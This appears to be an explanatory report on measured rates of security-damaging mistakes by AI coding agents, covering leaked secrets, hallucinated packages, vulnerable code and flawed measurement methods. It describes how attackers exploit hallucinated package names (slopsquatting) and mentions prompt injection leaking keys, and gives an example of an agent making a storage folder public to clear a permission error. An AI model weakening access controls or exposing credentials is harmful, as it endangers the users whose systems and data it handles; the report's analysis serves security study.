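# Rates of security-damaging mistakes by coding agents in real use

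## What counts as a security-damaging mistake, and how its rate is measured

Coding assistants and coding agents are programs that write software using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A coding assistant suggests code, usually a line or a block at a time, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It edits files, runs commands and saves its changes over many steps, often without a person approving each one. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the task to the model and checks whether the reply requests a tool, such as a file search or a test run. If the tool is sensitive, the harness may ask the user's permission. It then runs the tool, adds the result to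 the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model signals that the task is done.

Developers keep a program's files in a repository, save each change as a commit, and often propose a batch of commits as a pull request, which other people can review before merging it into the main version. Mistakes that damage security can enter at any of these points. Their rate is hard to determine because published figures cover different things and come from methods that vary in accuracy.

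### Five kinds of mistake

- A committed secret is a password, access token or API key (a string that lets one program use another's service) that ends up in a repository. A developer asks an agent to get a payment page working, and the agent pastes the live payment key into a settings file and commits it. Deleting the line later does not undo the leak, because the repository's history keeps the old version.
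- Most programs borrow routine functions from packages, which developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. Given a request for calendar export, for instance, a model may write an install command for a plausibly named package that nobody has published.
- An unsafe real package does exist, but it is outdated, vulnerable or malicious. An agent might add version 2.14 of Log4j, a Java logging library, years after researchers disclosed a flaw in that version through which attackers can run their own commands on a server.
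- Weakened access control lets people or programs reach what they should not. An agent that hits a "permission denied" error while uploading a file may make the whole storage folder public. The error goes away, and so does the protection.
- Vulnerable code is program logic that an attacker can turn against its owner. In the textbook case, SQL injection, a search form pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types a piece of command language can read other people's records.

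Much of the vocabulary comes from two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies weaknesses, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records vulnerabilities in particular pieces of software. A weakness is a general kind of defect, and a vulnerability is a specific instance of one (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026, *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*). The CWE also covers hard-coded passwords and missing login checks, so a study of "vulnerable code" may include some secrets and access-control failures. Counts also depend on the unit chosen. One entry in *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026), a dataset of flaws that built up over several commits, combines a hard-coded key with more than 200 unprotected API endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. It could defensibly be counted as one vulnerability, two weaknesses or more than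 200 exposed endpoints.

All five mistakes can arise from an ordinary request with no adversary involved. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or bug report that the agent will read, can also make an agent leak a key. It should be counted separately because its frequency depends on how many attackers are trying. The distinction is less clear for package errors, which attackers can exploit. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a malicious package under a name that models tend to hallucinate. In typosquatting, the name is a near-misspelling of a real package's name. A model that names the wrong package has still made a mistake, whether or not an attacker is waiting to exploit it.

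### From suggestion to exploitation

A mistake passes through several steps before it causes harm. A model suggests flawed code, a developer accepts it, someone commits it, a maintainer merges it, an operator deploys the program, and an attacker finds and exploits the flaw. When an agent has broad permissions, there may be no acceptance step. Not every flaw gets through all the steps, and how many do depends on the people and checks involved.

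A rate measured at one stage is a poor guide to the rate at the next. Suppose 10 of 100 suggestions contain a flaw and developers keep 50. If they choose without regard to security, they keep about 5 flawed suggestions and the rate stays at about 10%. If they reject 8 of the 10 flawed suggestions, the rate falls to 4%. If they keep all 10, perhaps because the insecure version runs immediately while the secure one throws errors, the rate doubles to 20%.

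Some mistakes can do damage before the code is deployed. A secret can do so as soon as the commit containing it becomes public. A malicious package can run its code on the developer's own machine during installation, before anyone commits anything. Installing a hallucinated package usually fails with an error message, unless someone has registered the name. Vulnerable code mostly has to be running on a system that an attacker can reach, and much of it poses no danger even then. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 security analysers and concluded that the vulnerabilities such tools detect are rarely exploitable.

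Studies examine code at different stages. In controlled studies, researchers set tasks for a model alone or for people using one, and they usually examine the code when the model suggests it. Field studies examine code, commits or sessions from people's own work, so they mostly find flaws that a developer has already let through.

### Numerators, denominators and baselines

A rate needs a numerator (the number of mistakes) and a denominator (the unit of work, such as a task, a commit, a file or 1,000 lines of code). A rate used to judge AI also needs a baseline, which is the rate of the same mistake in comparable work done without AI, or in all work. The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent and a group of people complete the same 100 tasks, and each side leaves 20 flaws, with no more than one per task. Both have flaws in 20% of tasks, but if the agent wrote more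 code, its rate per 1,000 lines would be lower.

| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Commits | 100 | 400 |
| Lines of code | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Flaws | 20 | 20 |
| Share of tasks with a flaw | 20% | 20% |
| Flaws per 100 commits | 20 | 5 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The agent's 20 flaws sound alarming when reported as one task in five and negligible when reported as 0.4 per 1,000 lines. The choice of unit also changes how the agent compares with people. Its flaw rate is the same as theirs per task, but twice as high per line and four times as high per commit.

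The choice of denominator can distort comparisons between AI and human code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, had models rewrite human functions from their written descriptions, and the AI versions were roughly half as long. If both had the same number of flaws per function, the AI code would have about twice as many per line. In the 1,226 repositories that Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *Agent or Human?*, the median commit signed by the agent Claude Code changed 60 lines, against 21 for commits with no sign of AI, so a per-commit rate gives the agent more code in which to make mistakes. Much of the field data comes from companies that sell security tools and choose their own denominators.

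Choosing a human baseline is even harder. Improta and colleagues have the cleanest design, which pairs each AI function with a human function for the same job, but it tests functions in isolation. Field studies have to compare agent code with human code from the same repositories. Older code is a poor baseline because human commits also changed over time, and Horikawa and colleagues found that they grew larger and wordier between 2020–21 and 2025–26. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, classified changes made by the agent Devin. New features made up 45% of the pull requests they could classify but only 21% of its direct commits, which were mostly bug fixes. If features and fixes attract different flaws, a comparison with human code that ignores the mix will attribute to the agent a difference caused by the type of work.

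### Detectors and their errors

Most large studies use software to count mistakes because nobody can read millions of commits by hand. Static analysis scans code for known insecure patterns without running it. Simpler tools look for risky functions, while more elaborate ones trace whether a user's input can reach a database command unchecked. Secret scanners search for strings that look like credentials, such as keys with a company's standard prefix, and some then test whether the key still works. Registry lookups query PyPI or npm to see whether a package name exists.

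All of these tools miss real mistakes and raise false alarms. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a typical false alarm, in which an analyser reports SQL injection because user input appears near a database query, although the program is safe because it passes that input separately from the command. A secret scanner may flag a dummy key in a tutorial and overlook a real password that happens to be an ordinary word. Registry lookups are the most objective check, but their results depend on the date. If an attacker registers a hallucinated name before the researcher looks it up, the researcher will count the most dangerous case in the sample as a real package. A careless lookup can also mistake a real package for a hallucination. For example, Python programs load the image library OpenCV as "cv2", but the registry lists it as "opencv-python".

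Two numbers describe these errors. Recall is the share of truly flawed items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Together they determine what a study will report:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 5% of 10,000 files contain a flaw, and the detector has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 300 of the 500 flawed files and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 clean ones. The reported rate is then 775 files in 10,000, or 7.75%. This is 55% higher than the true rate, even though the detector missed 40% of the flawed files, because there are far more clean files to flag by mistake.

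Detector errors also distort comparisons between AI and human code. If the true rate in human code is 2%, the same detector reports 6.1%. The AI code is 2.5 times as likely to contain a flaw, but the ratio of the observed rates is only about 1.3. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct an observed rate by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. This assumes that the detector performs equally well on AI and human code, which is far from certain when the two differ in style.

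Some papers use "false-positive rate" for the share of alerts that are false, which in the example would be 61%, not 5%. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) uses the term this way, so putting its average of 80.3% into the formula would give a wrong result.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the output of two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with reviewers' manual labels for 1,080 AI-written code samples. CodeQL flagged 34% of the samples that the reviewers judged vulnerable, and Semgrep flagged 54%. Semgrep's overall rate was still close to the reviewers' rate, at 40% of all samples against 39%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Only 65% of its individual verdicts were correct. Each task targeted one specific weakness, so the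 39% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary code. CodeQL flagged 20% of all samples, half as many as Semgrep, so two studies of the same code could report rates that differ by a factor of two because they used different tools.

Scanning tools also miss many older, real vulnerabilities. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) cites one test in which analysers for C missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities, and another in which seven Java tools together missed 70.9%. Detection is worse when tools scan one commit at a time and a flaw emerges from several commits that each look harmless. In *CrossCommitVuln-Bench*, per-commit scans missed 87% of such cases.

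### Deciding which code came from AI

Measuring a rate for AI-written code also requires knowing which code AI wrote. The most common evidence is a signature. Some agents commit under their own account, and others add a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for both, and for instruction files such as CLAUDE.md that developers leave for their agents. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection tools, also relies on commit signatures. Signatures are easy to search for, and the clearest ones are rarely wrong. But users can turn them off, and squashing a pull request's commits into one can erase them.

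Studies of signed commits miss much of the work agents do and largely cover the agents that sign. Robbes and colleagues report that over 40% of projects with some trace of an agent have none in their commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that searching only for Claude Code's own account turned up just 3.3% of the commits they found when they also searched commit messages. They also found only 843 traces of OpenAI's agent Codex in commits, although another dataset lists over 800,000 of its pull requests. Claude Code showed nearly the reverse pattern.

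Studies that identify AI code by agent signatures count unsigned AI code in the human baseline. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request of 8,770 added lines across 95 files that a maintainer closed as probably AI-generated. It had no agent signature, and the contributor reported using AI only for autocompletion. If hidden AI code resembles signed AI code, this misclassification makes AI and human code look more alike than they are. If people who hide their AI use also review the code less, or more, than people who disclose it, the direction of the error is unknown.

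Session logs give much better evidence, since they record the prompts, the agent's commands and its edits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses them to attribute committed code line by line, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) adds chat histories that developers had exported to public repositories. The sample is narrow because it includes only people who chose to record and publish their sessions, and SWE-chat omits sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent produced.

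Classifiers try to recognise AI code from its content, so they could find AI code that lacks a signature if they were accurate enough. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built one with a precision of 71.6% (the share of its "AI" labels that were correct) and a recall of 72.2%, on a test set that was half AI and half human. Those figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of the human code as AI-written (false positives). When applied to popular repositories, it estimated AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022. That is hard to believe, because GitHub's Copilot assistant first went on general sale that year, and false positives are the most likely explanation. Classifying whole commits is no easier. Horikawa and colleagues masked the signatures in a set of commits, 5.9% of which carried agent signatures, and tested detectors on them. The best detector had a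 precision of 33% and relied mostly on the length of the commit message, not on the code.

The remaining method is self-report, through surveys or statements that contributors attach to their work. It can cover private companies whose code outsiders may not inspect. But Khosravani and Mockus point out that respondents tend to give answers that reflect well on them, and that surveys cannot measure what AI contributed to actual commits. If a developer reports using AI every day, researchers still don't know which commits the AI wrote, so they cannot link any flaws to it.

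## Secrets committed to repositories

Programs need credentials to reach databases, payment services and AI models. In a safe setup, the credentials stay out of the code. The program reads them when it runs, either from environment variables (settings on the machine) or from a secrets manager (a service that stores credentials and provides them on request).

### How a secret gets into a commit

In the simplest case, a developer pastes a key into the prompt, and the agent writes it into a source file and commits it.

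Agents can also commit secrets in environment files. Many projects keep their keys in a file called .env and name it in an ignore list, so that Git, the program that records commits, skips it. If a new project has no ignore list yet and the agent runs "git add .", which selects every file that isn't ignored, the .env file goes into the commit with its keys. The sample settings in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code block the agent from reading .env files, but an agent can commit a file without reading it.

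Keys also end up in the files that configure the agent. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. Each connection goes through an MCP server, a program that gives the agent access to a service such as a database or design tool. The developer lists these servers in a configuration file, often with the credentials they need. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials. 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a login method that avoids copying a permanent key into a file.

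Setup guides make this worse. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) cites popular MCP guides that put the key directly in the configuration file, and database examples that include the username and password in the connection address. A person or agent who follows such a guide exactly will leak the credentials if they commit the file.

The last way secrets get committed is through the agent's settings file rather than through code. Claude Code asks permission before it runs many commands, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The tool saves the approved command, word for word, in a settings file inside the project folder. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a database command that contains the password. Once the user approves the command this way, the password is in the settings file, and if someone later commits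 the folder, the password is committed with it.

Public counts of commits that leak secrets do not distinguish keys added by the agent from keys added by the person, because a signature on a commit shows only that Claude Code took part.

### GitGuardian's figures for 2025

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew faster, by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of new secrets per commit fell by about 6% in a year when the use of coding agents rose sharply.

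Even the total number of leaked secrets depends on the detector. GitGuardian originally counted 23.77 million for 2024, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) still quotes that figure. GitGuardian has since rescanned its archive with a better filter for false alarms and now counts about 21 million for that year. GitHub put the number of leaks in 2024 at 39 million.

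GitGuardian reports that commits co-signed by Claude Code leaked a secret 3.2% of the time, against 1.5% for all public commits. The Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of the commits it scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contained a credential, but it is probably the number of secrets per 100 commits, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is 1.5%. In that case, a commit that adds an .env file with six keys counts six times.

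Claude Code's leak rate varied widely around the yearly average. It peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human baseline, and fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, level with that baseline. The tool's monthly public commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

These monthly figures are inconsistent with the headline yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate in the worst month, August. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was 13 per 1,000, so the yearly rate would be only about 26 per 1,000 even if every earlier month had been as bad as August. GitGuardian must have used different counting rules for the two sets of figures, but it does not explain the difference. The monthly trend is more useful because it is based on one method throughout.

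GitGuardian links the decline to the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025. The release may explain part of it, but the rate was already falling after August, and the number of commits was growing so quickly that the mix of users and projects probably changed. GitGuardian's 2025 sample of roughly 8 million Claude Code commits also covers only an early and small part of agent use. By December 1, 2026, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed about 187 million public commits and pull requests to Claude Code.

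### Does Claude Code leak twice as often as people?

Many readers took the headline to mean that AI tools doubled the leak rate compared with human developers. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) includes that claim. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reported that the two rates converged from about September, but not in its headline.

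The 1.5% baseline covers all public commits, including those made with AI, so using it as the human rate makes Claude Code look better than it is. Signed Claude Code commits are so few that removing them lowers the baseline only to 1.49%. Unsigned AI commits could matter much more. Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. If a fifth of the baseline consisted of unsigned AI commits that leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, the human rate would be about 1.1%, and Claude Code's rate would be about three times that.

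Commit length works in the opposite direction. Suppose every line, whoever wrote it, has the same small chance *p* of containing a secret. The chance that a commit of *n* lines contains at least one is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *p* when *p* is small.

If a typical commit leaks a secret 1.5% of the time, a commit twice as long with the same leak rate per line would leak one 1 − 0.985² = 2.98% of the time. Doubling the length would therefore account for nearly all of the gap GitGuardian reports.

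GitGuardian reports that from April 2025, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as the comparison group's. In August, when Claude Code's leak rate was 2.4 times the baseline, that difference in length would put its rate per line only about 20% above the human rate. GitGuardian gives two accounts of commit lengths after that. In one passage, it says the lengths had evened out by the end of the year, which would make the December rates about equal per line as well as per commit. In another, it says Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger, which would put their December rate per line below the human rate.

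Dividing by lines is a crude correction because secrets are not spread evenly through code. Three lines of configuration may add more risk than a thousand lines of tests. The size of the correction is also uncertain because GitGuardian reports only mean commit lengths, which a few enormous commits can inflate. Still, the difference in length is large enough that the doubled rate is not evidence that Claude Code is more likely than people to commit a secret when writing the same amount of code.

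The comparison also does not control for who is committing or what they are building. GitGuardian says on its page for the report that 54% of GitHub's active developers made their first commit in 2025. If beginners leak more keys and also use agents more, the agents' commits will have a higher leak rate even if the agents add no risk. Projects built around AI services may also need more keys than ordinary libraries do.

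GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone. It points out in its summary of the report that developers decide what to accept, edit or push, and can override a warning or ask the model to do something insecure. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) adds that less experienced developers may lack security awareness, so some leaks reflect human mistakes. This argument is fair for the co-signed commits, which a person ultimately made, but weaker for agents that commit and push under their own accounts, a group GitGuardian classifies separately.

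GitGuardian sells secret detection and recommends its own scanner in the report, so it benefits when leaks look common, whether people or agents cause them. The executive summary gives the doubled rate but omits the convergence by December. However, the company did publish the monthly figures and commit lengths, and most of the evidence against its headline claim comes from them.

### Other comparisons of AI and human work

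An older GitGuardian comparison counted repositories instead of commits. *Yes GitHub Copilot Can Leak Secrets* reports that 6.4% of a sample of about 20,000 repositories where Copilot was active contained at least one secret, against 4.6% of all public repositories. GitGuardian suggested that the models' code might be less secure, or that the tools push developers to put speed ahead of security. The difference could also arise because many public repositories are abandoned or nearly empty, while those in active development have had more commits in which to leak a secret. The comparison is mainly of historical interest, because Copilot then worked mostly by suggesting code for a person to accept.

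The same article mentions a Wuhan University researcher's study of 435 Copilot-written snippets from GitHub projects. Five of the snippets (1.15%) contained hardcoded credentials, but the figure has no human baseline.

The best available comparison suggests the opposite of GitGuardian's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the lines added in about 7,700 pull requests from five coding agents and 1,225 from humans for patterns that look like hardcoded credentials. The agent pull requests were opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). The human ones came from the same months, in repositories that also received agent pull requests.

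| Author | Pull requests analysed | With a credential pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 2.2% |
| All five agents | 7,708 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 4,570 | 0.5% |
| Cursor | 571 | 0.5% |
| Claude Code | 241 | 3.3% |

The odds that a pull request contained a credential pattern were 0.39 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Claude Code was the exception, with credential patterns in 3.3% of its pull requests, but that is about eight pull requests, and the 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 6.4% includes the human rate. Its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, so it probably produced fewer credential patterns per line than people did.

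Kraishan's study is not tied to a product and has a much better baseline than GitGuardian's. But its patterns can match dummy passwords in tests as well as real keys, so its percentages are not comparable with GitGuardian's. Agents were also not assigned to tasks at random, and people may give them smaller, safer jobs. Popular repositories have experienced maintainers, while many of GitGuardian's leaks may come from beginners' personal projects that nobody reviews, so both results could be right for the code they cover.

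### Leaks in the agents' own files

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. The rest include some that their owners had already revoked and some that can't be tested automatically, so 2,117 is a minimum. These files are a new place for secrets to leak, but so far a small one, with less than 0.1% of the year's total. GitGuardian doesn't report how many configuration files it searched, so the share of files that contain a secret is unknown.

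In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that it had searched public repositories and found 104,185 copies of the settings file where Claude Code saves approvals. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), 1,122 of these files, or 1.1%, contained real secrets, 1,379 in all. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 from older versions of the files, shared settings and saved chat transcripts. The combined 2,539 secrets were in 1,994 repositories, according to Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026). Apiiro did not try the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked.

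The risk grows with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files over 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The software around the model saves the command, so a more careful model would not fix this. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved full commands this way by default. After the report appeared, the head of Claude Code said Anthropic was considering a feature to strip secrets from the saved commands.

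The security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Of those files, 33 contained live credentials, or about one in 13. That is seven times Apiiro's rate, though from a far smaller sample and a different population. Both rates apply only to files that were already public. The share of Claude Code users who expose a key this way must be much lower, since most settings files never leave the developer's machine.

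### Controlled tests of credential handling

Controlled studies provide little evidence about ordinary leaks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the field, notes a lack of benchmarks that measure secret leakage under realistic development conditions. Existing tests are narrower in scope.

Researchers in Hong Kong collected GitHub files that contained credentials, removed the credentials and asked Copilot to fill the gaps. According to GitGuardian, 900 prompts produced 2,702 plausible keys, of which at least 200 were real ones that the researchers could find on GitHub. So a model can reproduce a stranger's key from memory when asked to fill in a missing credential. The test does not measure how often an agent commits its own user's key, which is the bigger danger in everyday work.

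One experiment in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often agents leak secrets. The agent's standing instructions forbid service-account passwords in source files, list the accounts, give each password's location in a secrets manager, and show examples of the forbidden code. A rule this explicit makes violations easy to score. But the experiment measures how well an agent follows that rule, and few users write one, so the results don't show how often agents leak secrets when nobody has mentioned the subject.

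A more useful test would give the agent an ordinary task, a working key in the prompt and a populated .env file with no .gitignore, then search the commits it makes. Even that would miss any key the agent printed to a log or terminal window that nobody saved, because repository scanners cannot find it there. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes similar gaps for skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. A skill's credentials may sit in its plain-language instructions or enter the model's context when a script prints them, and existing detectors cover neither case.

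### Private repositories and the life of a leaked secret

Most of the evidence on agents comes from public code, but secrets are more common in private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It attributes this to developers taking less care when they think outsiders cannot see the code. GitGuardian can scan private code only with the owner's permission, so the internal figure probably describes its customers. It does not break the figure down by AI use, and the leak rate of agents in private repositories is unknown.

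Valid secrets tend to stay valid after they leak. When GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026, 64% of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still were. For secrets from 2025, the share was 77%, according to GitGuardian's page for the report. These percentages exclude the many detected secrets that were never confirmed as valid.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. The company, which sells a secret scanner, searched an August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public repositories and tested the credentials it found in July 2026. Of these, 543,699 still worked, and half of those had been public for more than 784 days. The number of live credentials per million files rose from 3.72 for files last changed in 2014 to 11.09 for 2023 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. Most of that increase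 came before coding agents were in wide use, and part of it may only reflect that owners have had more time to revoke older keys.

GitHub now stops developers from uploading recognisable secrets to public repositories unless they override the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the leak rate for the types of secret it covers, but 51.8% of the live credentials were of types that the default settings don't block, including Google API keys and database connection strings. In GitGuardian's count, Google keys and PostgreSQL connection strings made up a third of the working secrets in MCP configuration files, so GitHub's main safeguard misses much of what developers leak when they connect an agent to other services.

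## Packages that do not exist

When a developer types "pip install requests", the package manager pip downloads and installs whatever the PyPI registry holds under that exact name. "npm install" does the same for JavaScript packages from the npm registry. In July 2026, PyPI listed about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Anyone with an email address can claim an unused name on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload (Churilov, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). If a model keeps naming a package that doesn't exist, whoever registers that name first decides what people download when they install it.

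### Why models invent names

A language model produces a package name as it does any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It can't check the registry unless the software around it provides access. If no package in the training data fits the request, the likeliest continuation may be a name assembled from familiar pieces. *Slopsquatting*, a report by Park for the security company Trend Micro, traces many invented names to this splicing. Others come from the wrong registry, as when a model answers a Python question with the name of an npm plugin. The problem is worst for new and niche technologies because the training data contains few real examples of them.

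Some invented names are based on the names of real packages. Python programs load the package python-dateutil with the line "import dateutil", so a model that writes "pip install dateutil" is requesting a name that differs from the package's. Churilov suggests that tutorials often use such informal names, which would explain why models from different companies make the same mistake.

Models often repeat the same invented package name when given the same prompt again. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Making a model's output less random lowered the rate of invented names but did not eliminate them, because an invented name is sometimes the model's most likely output.

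Slopsquatting is practical because models repeat the package names they invent. An attacker asks a popular model many coding questions, collects the package names that aren't in the registry, and uploads malware under some of them. Later, a developer asks the same model a similar question, gets the same name and installs the malware. Searching for names is cheap. Churilov asked each of five models about 40,000 questions for roughly $1,160 in fees, and uploading a package is free.

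### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large study. Half of their prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the other half were coding tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and the researchers compared the package names in the samples with lists taken from the two registries in January 2024.

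Of 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) were to packages not on those lists. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The invented references included 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names each appeared in the output of only one model.

These percentages are shares of package names, not of answers or installations. Only 7% of the output contained install commands. The researchers collected the other names by asking each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task would need. This imitates a developer who gets an error and asks the model for help, but it also counts names that a user would see only by asking.

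### Churilov's replication

Churilov, an independent researcher who mostly funded the work himself, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November he rechecked every suspect package name against the live registries. He used two lookup methods for each registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as missing only if all four checks failed to find it.

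Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to a package that did not exist when the model answered. The share of answers containing such a mention was lower, at 2.2% to 3.4%, because many answers name no package. Judging by their rates, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned packages about 30,000 times in 39,969 answers, or three times for every four answers, and GPT-5.4-mini did so about once for every two.

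Refusals also change the ranking of the models. Churilov counts a refusal when a model declines or returns no usable code, including an empty answer. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it still counts as a generation and so lowers the rate per generation. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the prompts, and it has the worst rate per mention but the best per generation. The last column of the table excludes refusals, which puts GPT-5.4-mini in the middle.

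| Model | Share of mentions | Share of generations | Refusals | Share of generations, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

Even the last column does not compare the models fairly, because a model that skips the hardest prompts is scored on an easier set. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its results may not reflect normal use.

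Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024 and that the open model in his sample, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer lags behind. The DeepSeek finding is solid, though it covers only that model. The comparison with 2024 is less certain because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and from the import statements that load packages, while Spracklen and colleagues rejected import statements as a source and relied mainly on asking the models. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their rates.

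Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.9% to 5.9% of Python generations contained an invented package, compared with 0.6% to 1.1% of JavaScript generations. In 2024 the order was reversed, with 15.8% of Python references and 21.3% of JavaScript references invented. Churilov tentatively suggests that models make more mistakes with Python package names because the names mix several styles and often differ from the ones used in code.

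The change may also come from the method. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models available by January 2025, and Python was already worse. On average, 23.1% of Python prompts and 14.7% of JavaScript prompts led to an invented package. Like Churilov, they read names from import statements, which can make correct Python code look wrong. Their rates are otherwise hard to compare with his, because they also counted real packages as invented if they first appeared after a model's training data ended, and some of their prompts deliberately asked for fictional packages. GPT-4o, the only closed model they tested, invented packages for 1.8% of JavaScript prompts, 3.5% of Python prompts and 11.0% of prompts in Rust, a language with a much smaller registry.

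The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were under 5% of the study's 2,282 distinct invented names, but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). The shared names averaged 26 mentions each, and the other invented names averaged fewer than two. An attacker who registered one of the shared names could therefore reach users of several companies' models.

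The registries already block some of these names. Four of the 16 npm names are in a namespace where only the owner can publish. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on an earlier version of his list open to registration. It did not say which ones, so the number of shared names that an attacker could claim is unknown.

### Why the published rates fell by a fifth

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1% of mentions, and a longer list of 127 shared names. Version 4, from November 2026, replaces those figures. The drop comes entirely from better checking of the same model answers.

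Churilov's corrections reduced the number of invented package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions he removed, 189 were correct import statements for real packages that are imported under a different name. Another 51 referred to packages that existed when the model answered but were missing from the outdated lists he had used before. He removed 44 more because no registry would accept them as names, for example because they contained spaces. The remaining 12 were unclear cases and a spelling variant. Import names were the largest correction for every model.

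Churilov still counted a name as an error if it also appeared in an install command. "import dateutil" is correct, but "pip install dateutil" fetches whatever package someone has registered under that name.

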